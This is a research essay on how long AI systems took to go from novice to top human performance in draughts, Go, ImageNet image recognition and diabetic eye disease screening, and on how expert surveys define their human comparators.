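The result is a weak solution, which gives the outcome of perfect play from the starting position and a strategy that achieves it. A program that follows the strategy gets at least a draw with either colour. A strong solution would give the correct result for every possible position, and nobody had one for draughts. If the opponent blunders, the weak solution may not contain the moves that turn the blunder into a win.

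The 2007 date is too strict an end point for the human range, because no human plays perfectly and Tinsley himself lost games. By the same standard, chess programs had not left the human range in 2006, since chess was unsolved. Perfect play is also a slightly different standard from Tinsley's skill, because a player who never loses may still win less often than he did against ordinary opponents. In addition, tournament games begin with three randomly chosen moves, while the proof covers the standard starting position and needed to solve only 19 of those openings. The date is best read as an upper limit, since from 2007 a program could be certain of at least a draw against any human who had ever lived in a game from the standard starting position.

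### Where the range starts

The earliest start date is 1952. AI Impacts' earlier page repeated an online timeline's statement that a program written that year could challenge a "respectable amateur". Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher and a pioneer of machine learning, began writing his draughts program at about that time, so 1952 probably marks the start of his work and is little evidence of how well the program played. No results show a program playing at that level so early.

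Samuel demonstrated his program on television on 24 February 1956. As evidence that it had reached beginner level, AI Impacts' page cites a rise in IBM's share price after the company showed the program to shareholders, which is weak evidence of playing strength. The page's notes include a more useful quotation from Schaeffer's 1997 book (reproduced at length in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*), which describes the program as easily able to beat novices. If so, it may have passed beginner level somewhat before the broadcast.

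The third candidate is the program's 1962 win over Robert Nealey. IBM's research newsletter called Nealey a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players, but he didn't win the state title until 1966. He called himself a master, though Schaeffer and Lake say the highest level he reached was the class below master.

The game was poorly played. Nealey turned a drawn position into a lost one by giving up the last piece guarding his back row, which let the program promote a piece to king. Later analysis with Chinook showed that the program then blundered too, but Nealey missed the draw.

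In a six-game rematch by post, Nealey won once and drew the other five. Schaeffer and Lake call this a decisive victory, which seems too strong for one win in six. Over all seven games the score was level, so the program was probably about as good as a strong local player. It was far weaker than the best players, though, and a few years later it lost all eight of its games against Oldbury and Walter Hellman, four against each, when the two were contesting the world championship.

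### How Nealey's title misdated the milestone

If Nealey had been a master, AI would have reached master level in 1962. Schaeffer and Lake credit a team at Duke University with the first program able to defeat masters, in the late 1970s. In May 1977 the Duke program beat the grandmaster Elbert Lowder in a friendly game. Accepting Nealey's title as proof that he was a master therefore puts the milestone about 15 years too early.

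The Duke program beat Lowder in one game, but he won the friendly match with two wins, one loss and two draws. Chinook beat him in a match in 1992. The date at which a program beat Lowder therefore differs by 15 years depending on whether one game or a match counts, although few programs were trying in between.

The error about Nealey has persisted. The timeline in Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* calls him a checkers master and moves the game to 1963. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* says only that he described himself as one. Other writers went much further, with several reporting in the second half of the 1970s that computers were already unbeatable at draughts, roughly 15 to 20 years too early.

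### Crossing times from 28 to 55 years

| End point | From the "respectable amateur" claim (1952) | From Samuel's television demonstration (1956) | From the win over Nealey (1962) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second place in the US National Open (1990) | 38 years | 34 years | 28 years |
| Tinsley forfeits the title match (1994) | 42 years | 38 years | 32 years |
| Match win over Lafferty (1995) | 43 years | 39 years | 33 years |
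| Clearly ahead of all living players (1996) | 44 years | 40 years | 34 years |
| Weak solution (2007) | 55 years | 51 years | 45 years |

The longest crossing is almost twice the shortest, but without the 2007 row the longest is 44 years. For the range from novice to best living player, the most defensible dates, 1956 and 1996, give 40 years. AI Impacts' figure of 38 years is close to that, even though the match behind its end date settled very little. If the range ends at master level, the crossing from 1956 took about 21 years.

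These figures don't measure how hard draughts was for AI, because hardly anyone worked on it for much of the period. Schaeffer blames the Nealey game, which he says led researchers to believe that Samuel had solved draughts. They moved to chess and largely ignored draughts for more than 25 years. When Schaeffer asked a Canadian funding official in 1992 why the agency had rejected his application, the official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game 30 years before.

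But subtracting those 25 years from the crossing time would be a mistake, because Chinook's deep searches and enormous tables of endgame positions needed fast computers with a great deal of storage. The team spent seven years, from 1989 to 1996, computing the tables for positions with up to eight pieces. When it repeated the work in 2001, it took a month. A team that started in 1970 would have had far slower machines than Schaeffer's, and might have spent most of the next two decades waiting for better ones.

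## Go: a European champion, a world-class player and the world number one

Go ranks run from complete novices to leading professionals, so a researcher can choose a comparator by naming a rank. The program AlphaGo also beat three professionals of increasing standing within two years. Go is therefore a good test of how much it matters whether the range ends at a typical expert or at the best human.

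### Kyu, dan and professional dan

Someone who has just learned the rules of Go usually ranks at about 30 kyu. Kyu numbers fall as a player improves, down to 1 kyu. The amateur dan ranks follow, rising from 1 to 7. Professionals have their own dan ranks from 1 to 9, and a 1-dan professional is roughly as strong as a 7-dan amateur. A 2-dan professional is therefore several ranks stronger than a 2-dan amateur.

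Amateur Go ranks correspond to handicaps. The weaker player starts with about one extra stone on the board for each rank of difference, which should give both players an even chance. Professional ranks are much closer together. Only two or three stones separate a 1-dan professional from a 9-dan professional, out of some 38 or 39 between 30 kyu and 9-dan professional.

Ranks are less useful at the very top because 9 dan is the highest, so ordinary 9 dan players have the same rank as the best player in the world. Countries and online servers also award ranks by different standards, and a 2 kyu in one country may be a 5 kyu in another. The chart in *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, puts everyone on one scale only by assuming that a stone is worth the same at every level and that a professional rank is worth a third of a stone.

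### The missing start date

Grace gives the crossing time as more than 30 years, from before 1987 to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. The exact start is unknown. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, but Grace did not know how well it played. The crossing could have taken anywhere from just over 30 years, if programs reached beginner level shortly before 1987, to 49 years, if Zobrist's program was already that good.

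The evidence for 1987 is a graph under the heading "Educated Guesswork" in Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). It combines estimates from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, and from a Go wiki. The early programs had no ratings to check these estimates against. A 1983 article put the best programs at about 20 kyu, though they often played on smaller boards. If that was right, programs were already ten ranks above a complete beginner in 1983, and the crossing took at least 34 years.

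### The Ing Prize

Better evidence comes from a staged prize offered by the Ing Foundation in Taiwan, which ran an annual tournament for Go programs from 1985 to 2000. The winner could then play young human players for further money. The foundation had fixed the stages in advance, and computer-go.info lists them. The first paid 100,000 Taiwanese dollars for winning two games out of three with a 17-stone handicap. The handicap shrank at each later stage, and the last paid 40 million, more than a million US dollars, for winning four games out of seven on even terms.

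Goliath won the 17-stone prize in 1991. HandTalk won the 15-stone and 13-stone prizes in 1995 and the 11-stone prize in 1997. No program won at nine stones. The tournament winners of 1998 and 1999 lost all three of their games at that handicap. Wulu also lost all three in 2000, against local youngsters of dan level according to computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships* (2000), and the prize offer then expired.

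The human opponents were defined less precisely than the handicaps. computer-go.info describes them as trainee professionals of about amateur 6 dan, but the site's *Million-dollar prize on offer* (1998) calls them recently qualified professionals. According to the Taipei Times (2006), the million-dollar prize was for beating a human professional. The actual opponents included a 16-year-old 6 dan in 1989, three 12-year-old 3 dans in 1993, and a nine-year-old and two ten-year-olds in 1995. A three-rank difference between opponents is worth about three stones, more than the gap between one stage and the next.

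Programs improved by six stones from 1991 to 1997. At that rate, they would have played the trainees on even terms by about 2008. This fits the 1998 forecast on computer-go.info that there was little prospect of even games for at least ten years. A later program won a three-game match on even terms against an amateur 6 dan in 2015, so the extrapolation may have been as much as seven years too optimistic.

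Goliath's opponents in 1991 were 5 dans, so winning with a 17-stone handicap implies a level of about 13 kyu. Extrapolating backwards at the same rate of one rank a year puts 30 kyu in 1974, which would make the crossing about 43 years. This is a rough guess, but it suggests that the true figure is well above 30 years.

HandTalk's apparent rank varied enormously with the opponent, which is one reason not to trust any single estimate far. Its 1997 prize implies about 6 kyu. In 1998 it beat a ten-year-old girl with a club rank of 3 dan on even terms. That same year, Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu who had spent many games studying its weaknesses, gave it a 17-stone handicap and still won, which implies 22 kyu or worse. The three results span more than 20 ranks, over half the distance from beginner to top professional, though Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker.

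### Three professionals in 19 months

DeepMind, a research company owned by Google, developed AlphaGo. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest plausible moves, a second to estimate who was winning, and a search that combined the two to look ahead. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional with 18 international titles, by four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world number one, by three games to none.

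Fan is the closest of the three to a typical expert, and Ke is the best human. Their matches against AlphaGo were 19 months apart. Counting from 1987, the crossing lasted almost 29 years if it ended with Fan, just over 29 if it ended with Lee, and just over 30 if it ended with Ke. The choice of endpoint therefore changes the crossing time by about 5%. The start date is uncertain by 19 years, from 1968 to 1987, which is twelve times the gap between the Fan and Ke matches.

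The match scores alone are weak evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player. A player would beat an exact equal 5–0 about 3% of the time, 4–1 or better about 19% of the time, and 3–0 about 13% of the time. By itself, then, the 3–0 win over Ke is weaker evidence than the 5–0 win over Fan.

Much stronger evidence came between the two later matches. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that a version called AlphaGo Master beat the strongest human professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Even a program with a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than 5% of the time. January 2017 is therefore a defensible end date too, though online games are less formal than a match.

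### The 11% argument

Grace noted that beating Ke did not show AlphaGo to be better overall, and gave a separate argument for 2017. In October that year, DeepMind published results for a newer version, AlphaGo Zero, which had won 89 of 100 games against Master, the version that defeated Ke (DeepMind, 2017). Grace reasoned that if Master would win more than 11% of its games against Ke, Zero would win more than half.

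The reasoning depends on odds, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has odds of 10^(D/400). Rating differences add up, so odds multiply. If Master's chance of beating Ke in a game is p, then

odds of Zero beating Ke = (89/11) × p/(1 − p).

Zero is the favourite against Ke if p, Master's chance of beating Ke, is greater than 0.11, since p/(1 − p) must exceed 11/89. Zero's 89 wins in 100 games against Master correspond to a rating lead of about 363 points, so Zero would have been at least Ke's equal even if Master had been as much as 363 points weaker than Ke.

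Master almost certainly passed that threshold, because a player with an 11% chance of winning each game would win three in a row about once in 750 attempts. The 89% is an estimate from 100 games, but sampling error only moves the threshold to between about 5% and 17%.

A more serious doubt is whether Zero's lead over Master would carry over in full to a human, as the multiplication assumes. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *CGOS source on github* described how strength fails to add up consistently among top programs. Two programs may repeatedly play the same complicated opening, where one has a blind spot and starts the game at a disadvantage. The score between them then partly measures that one opening. Zero and Master were also similar programs, with the same network design and learning algorithm.

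In Sonas's chess figures, programs gained about 200 points against other programs but only 62 against people, which gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If Zero's lead shrank in the same proportion, from 363 points to about 113, Master would have needed to win 34% of its games against Ke rather than 11%. A player with a 34% chance per game would win three in a row about 4% of the time, so the match result still favours Grace's conclusion. But the argument concerns the version published in October, so it supports 2017 as the year and not May as the month.

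Zero also crossed the human range in training far faster than the field did. Silver and colleagues started a first copy from random moves. After three hours it played like a human beginner, and after 36 hours it was better than the version that beat Lee. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, far more than any person could. One milestone in surveys of AI researchers instead requires a program to learn from only as many games as a top player has played.

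### Starting from a strong amateur

Forecasters may care more about how long programs took to go from challenging a good club player to beating anybody than about when they overtook novices. Programs first held stable amateur dan ranks on KGS, an online Go server. The program Zen began playing there on 26 March 2009 and quickly reached 1 dan, according to *Forty-sixth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2009). Forum user yoyoma (2010) reported in *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* that it was the first program to hold 3 dan for at least 20 games. Zen was holding 5 dan by June 2011, according to yoyoma's *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, and 6 dan by March 2012.

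| Start point | Fan Hui, October 2015 | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Ke Jie, May 2017 | 19 months as a share of the longest crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, 30 kyu (before 1987) | more than 28 years | more than 29 years | more than 30 years | about 5% at most |
| 1 dan on KGS (April 2009) | 6.5 years | 6.9 years | 8.1 years | 20% |
| 3 dan on KGS (August 2010) | 5.2 years | 5.6 years | 6.8 years | 23% |
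| 5 dan on KGS (June 2011) | 4.3 years | 4.8 years | 5.9 years | 27% |
| 6 dan on KGS (March 2012) | 3.6 years | 4.0 years | 5.2 years | 31% |

If the crossing starts at 6-dan, ending it with Ke instead of Fan makes it 44% longer. The 19 months between the two matches make up nearly a third of that longer crossing, though they hardly matter when measured against the whole history of Go programs.

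Progress over these years was uneven. From 2006 programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program evaluates moves by playing many partly random games to the end, with more games for moves that have done well so far. In August 2008 a program needed nine handicap stones to beat an 8-dan professional. By March 2012 Zen could beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, with four. Then improvement against professionals stalled. In March 2015 Chikun Cho, another 9 dan, lost to one program at four stones but beat another at three.

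Go players did not expect the pause. When yoyoma (2012), in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, asked how long 7 dan would take, 22 of the 27 voters chose less than two years, but Zen took nearly four, reaching it in January 2016. By then AlphaGo had already beaten Fan, although DeepMind kept the result secret until the week Zen reached 7 dan. AlphaGo had also beaten Zen in 86% of games while giving it four stones, so the best program had improved by more than four stones. At the previous rate of one stone a year, a gain of about that size would have taken until 2019 or 2020. Measuring from Zen's 7-dan date to AlphaGo's win over Fan gives a crossing time of minus three months, because it mistakenly follows Zen when AlphaGo was ahead.

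The KGS dates may also be too early, because Zen earned its best ranks at about 15 seconds a move, a speed that suits programs. Results from longer games against known opponents are mixed. John Tromp, a 2 dan, settled a bet in December 2010 by beating The Many Faces of Go 4–0. Zen, which already held 3 dan on KGS, did not play in that match, but it beat Tromp 3–1 in a rerun in January 2012. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan, beat Zen 3–1 in 2015, three years after Zen reached 6 dan on KGS.

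Zen did win a three-game match without a handicap against another 6 dan, Wen-Chih Chen, earlier in 2015. If the count starts at that match, AI took less than ten months to go from strong amateur to European champion and between 20 and 29 months to reach the world number one. With this late start, using Ke rather than Fan as the endpoint at least triples the crossing time.

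## Image recognition: ranges set by a handful of people

Chess, draughts and Go had ranked players long before programs could challenge them, but nobody ranks people at sorting photographs. Researchers who want a human score for image recognition therefore have to find someone to take the test. AI Impacts reported that AI took three years to cross the human range on ImageNet, from the level of an untrained person in 2012 to that of a trained one in 2015. This estimate depends on the scores of six people. For diabetic eye disease, AI Impacts had scores from 14 specialists and none from beginners.

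### How the ImageNet contest kept score

ImageNet contains more than 14 million photographs, which people sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, researchers entered programs in an annual contest that used 1,000 of those categories. Every team trained its program on the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the organisers tested the programs on others whose labels they had withheld.

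The main measure was top-5 error. A program lists up to five categories for each picture, and top-5 error is the percentage of pictures whose official label is not among them. According to the rules on the ImageNet website, programs get more than one guess because a photograph may show several objects but have only one label, and a program shouldn't be penalized for naming another object that is really there.

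*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the winners' errors for the first five contests: 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011, 16.4% in 2012, 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error was 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. The organisers changed some categories in 2011 and 2012, so the first two figures are not strictly comparable with the rest.

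AI Impacts used slightly different figures for two of those years. For 2012 it used 15.3%, the winning team's error with extra training pictures. For 2015 it used 4.49%, the error of a single ResNet network, although the winning ResNet entry combined several networks. Neither choice changes the year AI passed a human score.

### Five volunteers and two annotators

To find a start point, members of AI Impacts and a few friends took the test using an interface built by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy. The five of them got between 11% and 26% of the pictures wrong, with a median of 19%. There was no time limit, so each person kept looking for better answers until they lost patience.

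The end point comes from Russakovsky and colleagues, who had two people practise before taking the test. Karpathy, a co-author, practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 with an error rate of 5.1%. The other annotator practised on 100 pictures and then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%. Russakovsky and colleagues call both of them experts, but the less practised one did worse than the best of the untrained volunteers.

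Karpathy writes on his website that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet", and that he had to learn a lot about dog breeds for the job. At the annotators' pace of about one picture a minute, 500 practice pictures would take a little over eight hours. The trained human at the top of this range is therefore a computer scientist with about a day's practice, whereas the leading chess and Go players had spent most of their lives on the game. AI Impacts acknowledged that nobody knows how well a talented person with thorough training would do.

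More practice would probably have helped a lot, because both annotators often overlooked the right category in the list of 1,000. Nearly half of the less practised annotator's errors were oversights of this kind, and without them the error rate would have been about 6.1% instead of 12.0%. Karpathy made about 76 errors, 18 by overlooking the right category and 28 by confusing similar animals. His error rate would have been 3.9% without the oversights and 2.0% without either kind of error.

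### Crossing times from minus one year to six

The table pairs each possible start point with each possible end point. Each date is the year a program first had a lower error than the person or people named.

| Start point | Less practised annotator, 12.0% (2013) | Karpathy, 5.1% (2015) | Both annotators combined, 2.4% (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst volunteer, 26% (2011) | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
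| Median volunteer, 19% (2012) | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
| Best volunteer, 11% (2014) | minus 1 year | 1 year | 3 years |

The figure is negative because the best volunteer was better than the annotator, so AI passed the annotator, the supposed end of the range, before it passed the best volunteer, the start. The top row is the least reliable because the 2011 winner beat the worst volunteer by only 0.2 percentage points, and on an older list of categories.

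The 2.4% in the last column is Russakovsky and colleagues' estimate of the error rate an "optimistic" human might achieve. It comes from 204 pictures that both annotators labelled, of which they both got five wrong. A picture counted as correct if either of them got it right, so no individual has this score, and the pair had up to ten guesses per picture where a program gets five. With so few misses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The estimate is useful mainly as a reminder that someone could do better than Karpathy, and it is too weak to set a date.

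The published crossing time of three years is more robust than its sample of six people suggests. Programs improved so much between the 2011 and 2012 contests that any median error between 16.4% and 25.8% for untrained people gives 2012 as the start date. AI Impacts' median could be seven percentage points too low or two and a half too high without changing that date.

If Karpathy is the comparator, the end date of 2015 is also secure, but the month isn't. In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* and said that, to their knowledge, it was the first published result to surpass humans on this test. They also cautioned that it didn't make machine vision better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Karpathy's 5.1% has a standard error of nearly 0.6 points, because he labelled only 1,500 pictures, so the February result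 was effectively a tie. The winning entry in that year's contest had an error rate 1.5 points below his, too large a gap to be luck.

The crossing would have taken noticeably longer with a stronger human comparator. The winning error halved about every 16 months from 2012 to 2015, but from 2015 to 2017 it fell so slowly that halving it would take three years.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* used the same contest results and the same score from Karpathy but named the levels differently. It treats about twice his 5.1% error rate as beginner level, 5.1% as average human performance and half of it as superhuman. It dates these levels to 2013, 2015 and 2017, so the whole crossing takes four years. The first date is a little early, because twice 5.1% is 10.2% and no winner was below that until 2014. The larger problem is calling Karpathy average, when the median untrained volunteer made nearly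 four times as many errors.

### What the untrained score measures

The untrained volunteers may have scored low because of weak eyesight or simply because they didn't know the categories. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), Mayo, Cummings and colleagues asked people to identify pictures from ImageNet and a similar collection by choosing among 50 kinds of household object. With ten seconds per picture, people in the laboratory were right nearly every time. Online participants scored about ten points lower, which the researchers attribute mainly to distraction.

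This test was easier than the contest because the researchers had cropped each picture around the object and chosen categories that were unlike one another. Still, ordinary people recognised ordinary objects almost perfectly, which suggests that the volunteers' 19% error came mostly from an unfamiliar list and from closely related animals. On a test limited to familiar objects, untrained people would start near the top of the scale. AI would then reach the start of the human range much later and have little of it left to cross.

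### Better-trained labellers and cleaner labels

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues measured human performance far more thoroughly in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). They first replaced the top-5 measure, which they considered too lenient. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can list all five and be marked correct. But allowing only one guess would be too harsh, because about 18% of the pictures had more than one correct label.

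The researchers settled on multi-label accuracy, which gives each participant one guess per picture and accepts any label that is correct for it. To find the correct labels, three of them went through every answer that 72 published models had given for about 40,000 pictures and marked each one right or wrong.

Five of the researchers then took the test as the human comparison group. They trained on 3,000 pictures, with special exercises on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys, and wrote a guide to telling similar categories apart. During the test they could look at 100 example pictures per category, whereas Karpathy had 13. Over four weeks, each labelled 2,000 pictures, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the researchers had collected earlier by closely following ImageNet's original procedure.

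| Participant | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring labeller | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Median labeller | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Highest-scoring labeller | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| Best model in the study | 95.5% | 89.6% |

On the original pictures, the best model of 2020 beat two of the five labellers and came within 0.2 points of the median one. Shankar and colleagues estimate that all five were 3 to 9 points better than the models of early 2015, when researchers first announced superhuman results. The end date moves from 2015 to about 2020 if models are compared with the median of these labellers, and later still if they are compared with the best. The longer training and the stricter measure each explain part of the change, and the best of five people will also usually outscore the best of two.

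Testing on the newer pictures in ImageNetV2 moves the end date even later. All five labellers did about as well on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, but the models lost 5 to 8 points, and none matched even the lowest-scoring person. Models trained on ImageNet may have learned patterns specific to that collection that help less on other pictures. People don't have that advantage on ImageNet because they have spent their lives looking at other things.

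Wrong labels also make small differences in error rate harder to interpret. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller) estimates that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only five wrong labels in 1,500 test pictures, or 0.3%. The two teams used different pictures and methods, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But if the higher figure is even roughly right, comparing error rates of 5.1% and 4.94% partly tests who is better at predicting the labellers' mistakes.

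By 2022 the best models had probably passed the best of the five labellers too. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports accuracies of 97% and above on the multi-label test, and its reviewers found that nearly half of the answers marked as mistakes were correct. Correcting for this would raise a score of 97% to about 98.5%, compared with 97.3% for the best labeller. The reviewers still judged 40% of the models' mistakes obviously wrong.

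Counting from 2012, programs took about eight years to reach the median of the well-trained labellers and about ten to reach the best. These figures assume that untrained people would have compared with programs in the same way under the new measure, which nobody has tested. AI Impacts' figure of three years is fair for the time programs took to get from the level of a novice to that of someone with a day's practice, but ten years is better supported for the time from novice to well-trained person.

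### Diabetic eye disease: two numbers instead of one

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. A screening test can make two kinds of mistake, so researchers measure it with two numbers. Sensitivity is the percentage of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the percentage of people without the disease whom it clears. A doctor who referred every patient to hospital would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

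Johnson sets the end point at the average performance of 14 ophthalmologists (eye doctors) from several studies, a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 95%. The studies compared each doctor with the combined judgement of several experts. Nobody measured a novice, so the crossing starts with the first algorithm Johnson could find, a 1996 one with a sensitivity of 88.4% and a specificity of 83.5%.

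Johnson's page, first published in November 2018, gives a figure of ten years for the crossing. The figure should be twenty, and an update in January 2021 did not correct it.

To count as better than the specialists, an algorithm had to beat them on both sensitivity and specificity. This rules out three results that Johnson lists from the intervening years, all of which beat the specialists at finding disease but raised far too many false alarms. An algorithm from 2007 had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 77%, one from 2013 had 97% and 59%, and one from 2016 had 94% and 72%.

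Johnson then marks the end of the crossing with an algorithm that Google published in November 2016, and quotes a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4%. This result also fails the page's rule, because its specificity is below 95%.

The 2016 date still holds, though, because the same algorithm had another setting. The algorithm gives each image a score, and its users choose a threshold, called an operating point, above which they treat the patient as having the disease. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) reported two operating points, and Johnson quoted the one that favours sensitivity. At the other, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1% on the same images, which beats the average specialist on both. On a second set of images it had 87.0% and 98.5%, so it passed there too.

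An algorithm's performance is therefore best plotted as a curve through all its operating points, and a doctor's as a single point. Google Research's *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease* shows the algorithm's curve alongside points for eight ophthalmologists. This is better evidence than Johnson's average because the algorithm and the ophthalmologists all judged the same 9,963 images. An algorithm surpasses a doctor if some point on its curve has both higher sensitivity and higher specificity, even if the operating point its makers advertise does not.

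### How much a missed case matters

Requiring a win on both numbers is a strict rule, and it dates the crossing later than some reasonable alternatives would. The table shows what each result would mean for 1,000 patients, of whom 122 have disease that needs referral, the same proportion as in a large London screening programme.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
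| Average specialist | 82% | 95% | 22 | 44 |
| 1996 algorithm | 88.4% | 83.5% | 14 | 145 |
| 2016 algorithm, set for sensitivity | 97.5% | 93.4% | 3 | 58 |
| 2016 algorithm, set for specificity | 90.3% | 98.1% | 12 | 17 |

The 1996 algorithm would miss about eight fewer cases than the specialist and raise about 101 more false alarms. If missing a case is more than 13 times as bad as a false alarm, the algorithm was already the better screener in 1996. That ratio is plausible for a disease that can blind people. By the same reasoning, the 2016 algorithm's sensitive setting is also better than the specialist, even though it fails Johnson's rule, because it misses 19 fewer cases and raises 14 more false alarms.

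Johnson's view is also defensible, because the 1996 algorithm may have done well on sensitivity only because its threshold was low. If its scores for healthy and diseased eyes formed two bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold until specificity reached 95% would have cut its sensitivity to about 70%, well below the specialists' 82%. By this estimate, the algorithm was worse than the specialists at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones.

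The same calculation puts the algorithms from 2007, 2013 and early 2016 at between 57% and 69%, no better than the one from 1996. Differences between the sets of patients may hide some progress. But if the pattern is right, AI stayed below the specialists for most of those twenty years and then passed them in one step, when Google trained a neural network on about 128,000 images. A comparison with novices might have made little difference to the date AI passed the specialists, but the date it reached novice level could have been any time before or during the plateau.

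### Eight systems on the same patients

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. The developers had not trained their systems on these images and could not see the human grades. The researchers counted a system as correct if it agreed with the programme's final human grade on whether the patient needed a referral.

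| System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.9% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 75.4% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 74.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 60.2% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 56.0% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 39.9% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 30.5% |

All eight exceed the average specialist's sensitivity of 82%, but none comes close to a specificity of 95%, so all are still within the human range by Johnson's rule. The English screening programme sets an easier standard for its human graders, who need a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80%. Remidio is the only one of the eight that meets it, though the 1996 algorithm's published figures would have met it too. Johnson's average specialist would have failed on sensitivity.

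The systems in this study were meant to pick out patients whose images a person should check, so missing a case, which could lead to a patient losing their sight, was worse than taking up some of a grader's time with a false alarm. A positive result could mean mild disease that needed no referral, or an image too poor to assess. Six of the eight systems also had a second setting that raised fewer false alarms but caught less disease. The results therefore do not show that the technology had become worse since 2016.

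The systems did much better on serious disease, flagging 96.7% to 99.8% of patients with moderate-to-severe retinopathy that had not reached the most advanced stage. The programme's first-line human graders marked 95.4% of those patients for referral, and Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems did at least as well as the graders.

But the two results aren't quite comparable, because a system could flag a patient for any sign of disease, while the graders also had to judge that the patient needed a referral. The graders noticed at least some disease in 99.4% of these patients, and only three of the eight systems flagged a higher share.

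Comparisons between systems can also depend on the patients. According to *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers*, a review from October 2026, a deep-learning system had a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 91.6% in a large multi-ethnic evaluation. One of these scores is higher than the average specialist's and the other is lower. The review cautions that cameras, image quality and definitions of disease differ between studies.

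Testing several systems on the same patients removes those differences, but it doesn't give a single crossing date for AI as a whole. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) describes a comparison of seven systems on images from 23,724 American veterans. Their sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than the human graders. If the crossing ends when the best available system passes the graders, a clinic that bought one of the other systems could still be using one worse than its own staff after that date.

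## How surveys of AI researchers word their milestones

For board games and image recognition, researchers mostly chose the comparators after they knew how well the programs had done. A forecasting survey has to define its comparators in advance, in a line or two that every respondent will read the same way. The best-known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its tasks include folding laundry and proving theorems, and its comparators range from a complete novice to the best players in the world.

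### How the survey works

The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), went to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at either of two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 responded. The questionnaire covered 32 tasks, but each person saw only a random few, so each task received between 24 and 52 forecasts. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), had 2,778 respondents and 39 tasks, with about 250 forecasts for each task.

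Respondents forecast when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. They were supposed to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. This is sensible, since a milestone can come late simply because few people are working on it, as happened in draughts. But nobody can observe feasibility directly unless a laboratory tries the task.

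Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of success by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

In 2023 that year was less than a decade away for all but six of the 39 tasks. (The preprint of the same paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives the number of exceptions as four but lists six.) The exceptions included wiring a new house, at 17 years, and writing a high-quality machine learning paper, at 19. The longest forecast was 27 years, for solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

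### The human in each task

The table groups the 2016 tasks by the kind of human the AI had to match or beat. Each number is how many years after 2016 respondents thought AI would have a 50% chance of success.

| Comparator | Tasks and median years |
|---|---|
| Human novice | Half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play (6.6); a randomly chosen computer game after less than ten minutes' play (12.4) |
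| Bilingual person unskilled at translation | Translating most kinds of text (8.0) |
| Typical human | Transcribing accented speech in a noisy place (7.8); recognising an object after seeing one picture of it (9.4) |
| Median clothing-shop employee | Folding laundry (5.6) |
| Telephone banking staff | Helping customers by phone (8.2) |
| Professional game testers | All Atari games (8.8) |
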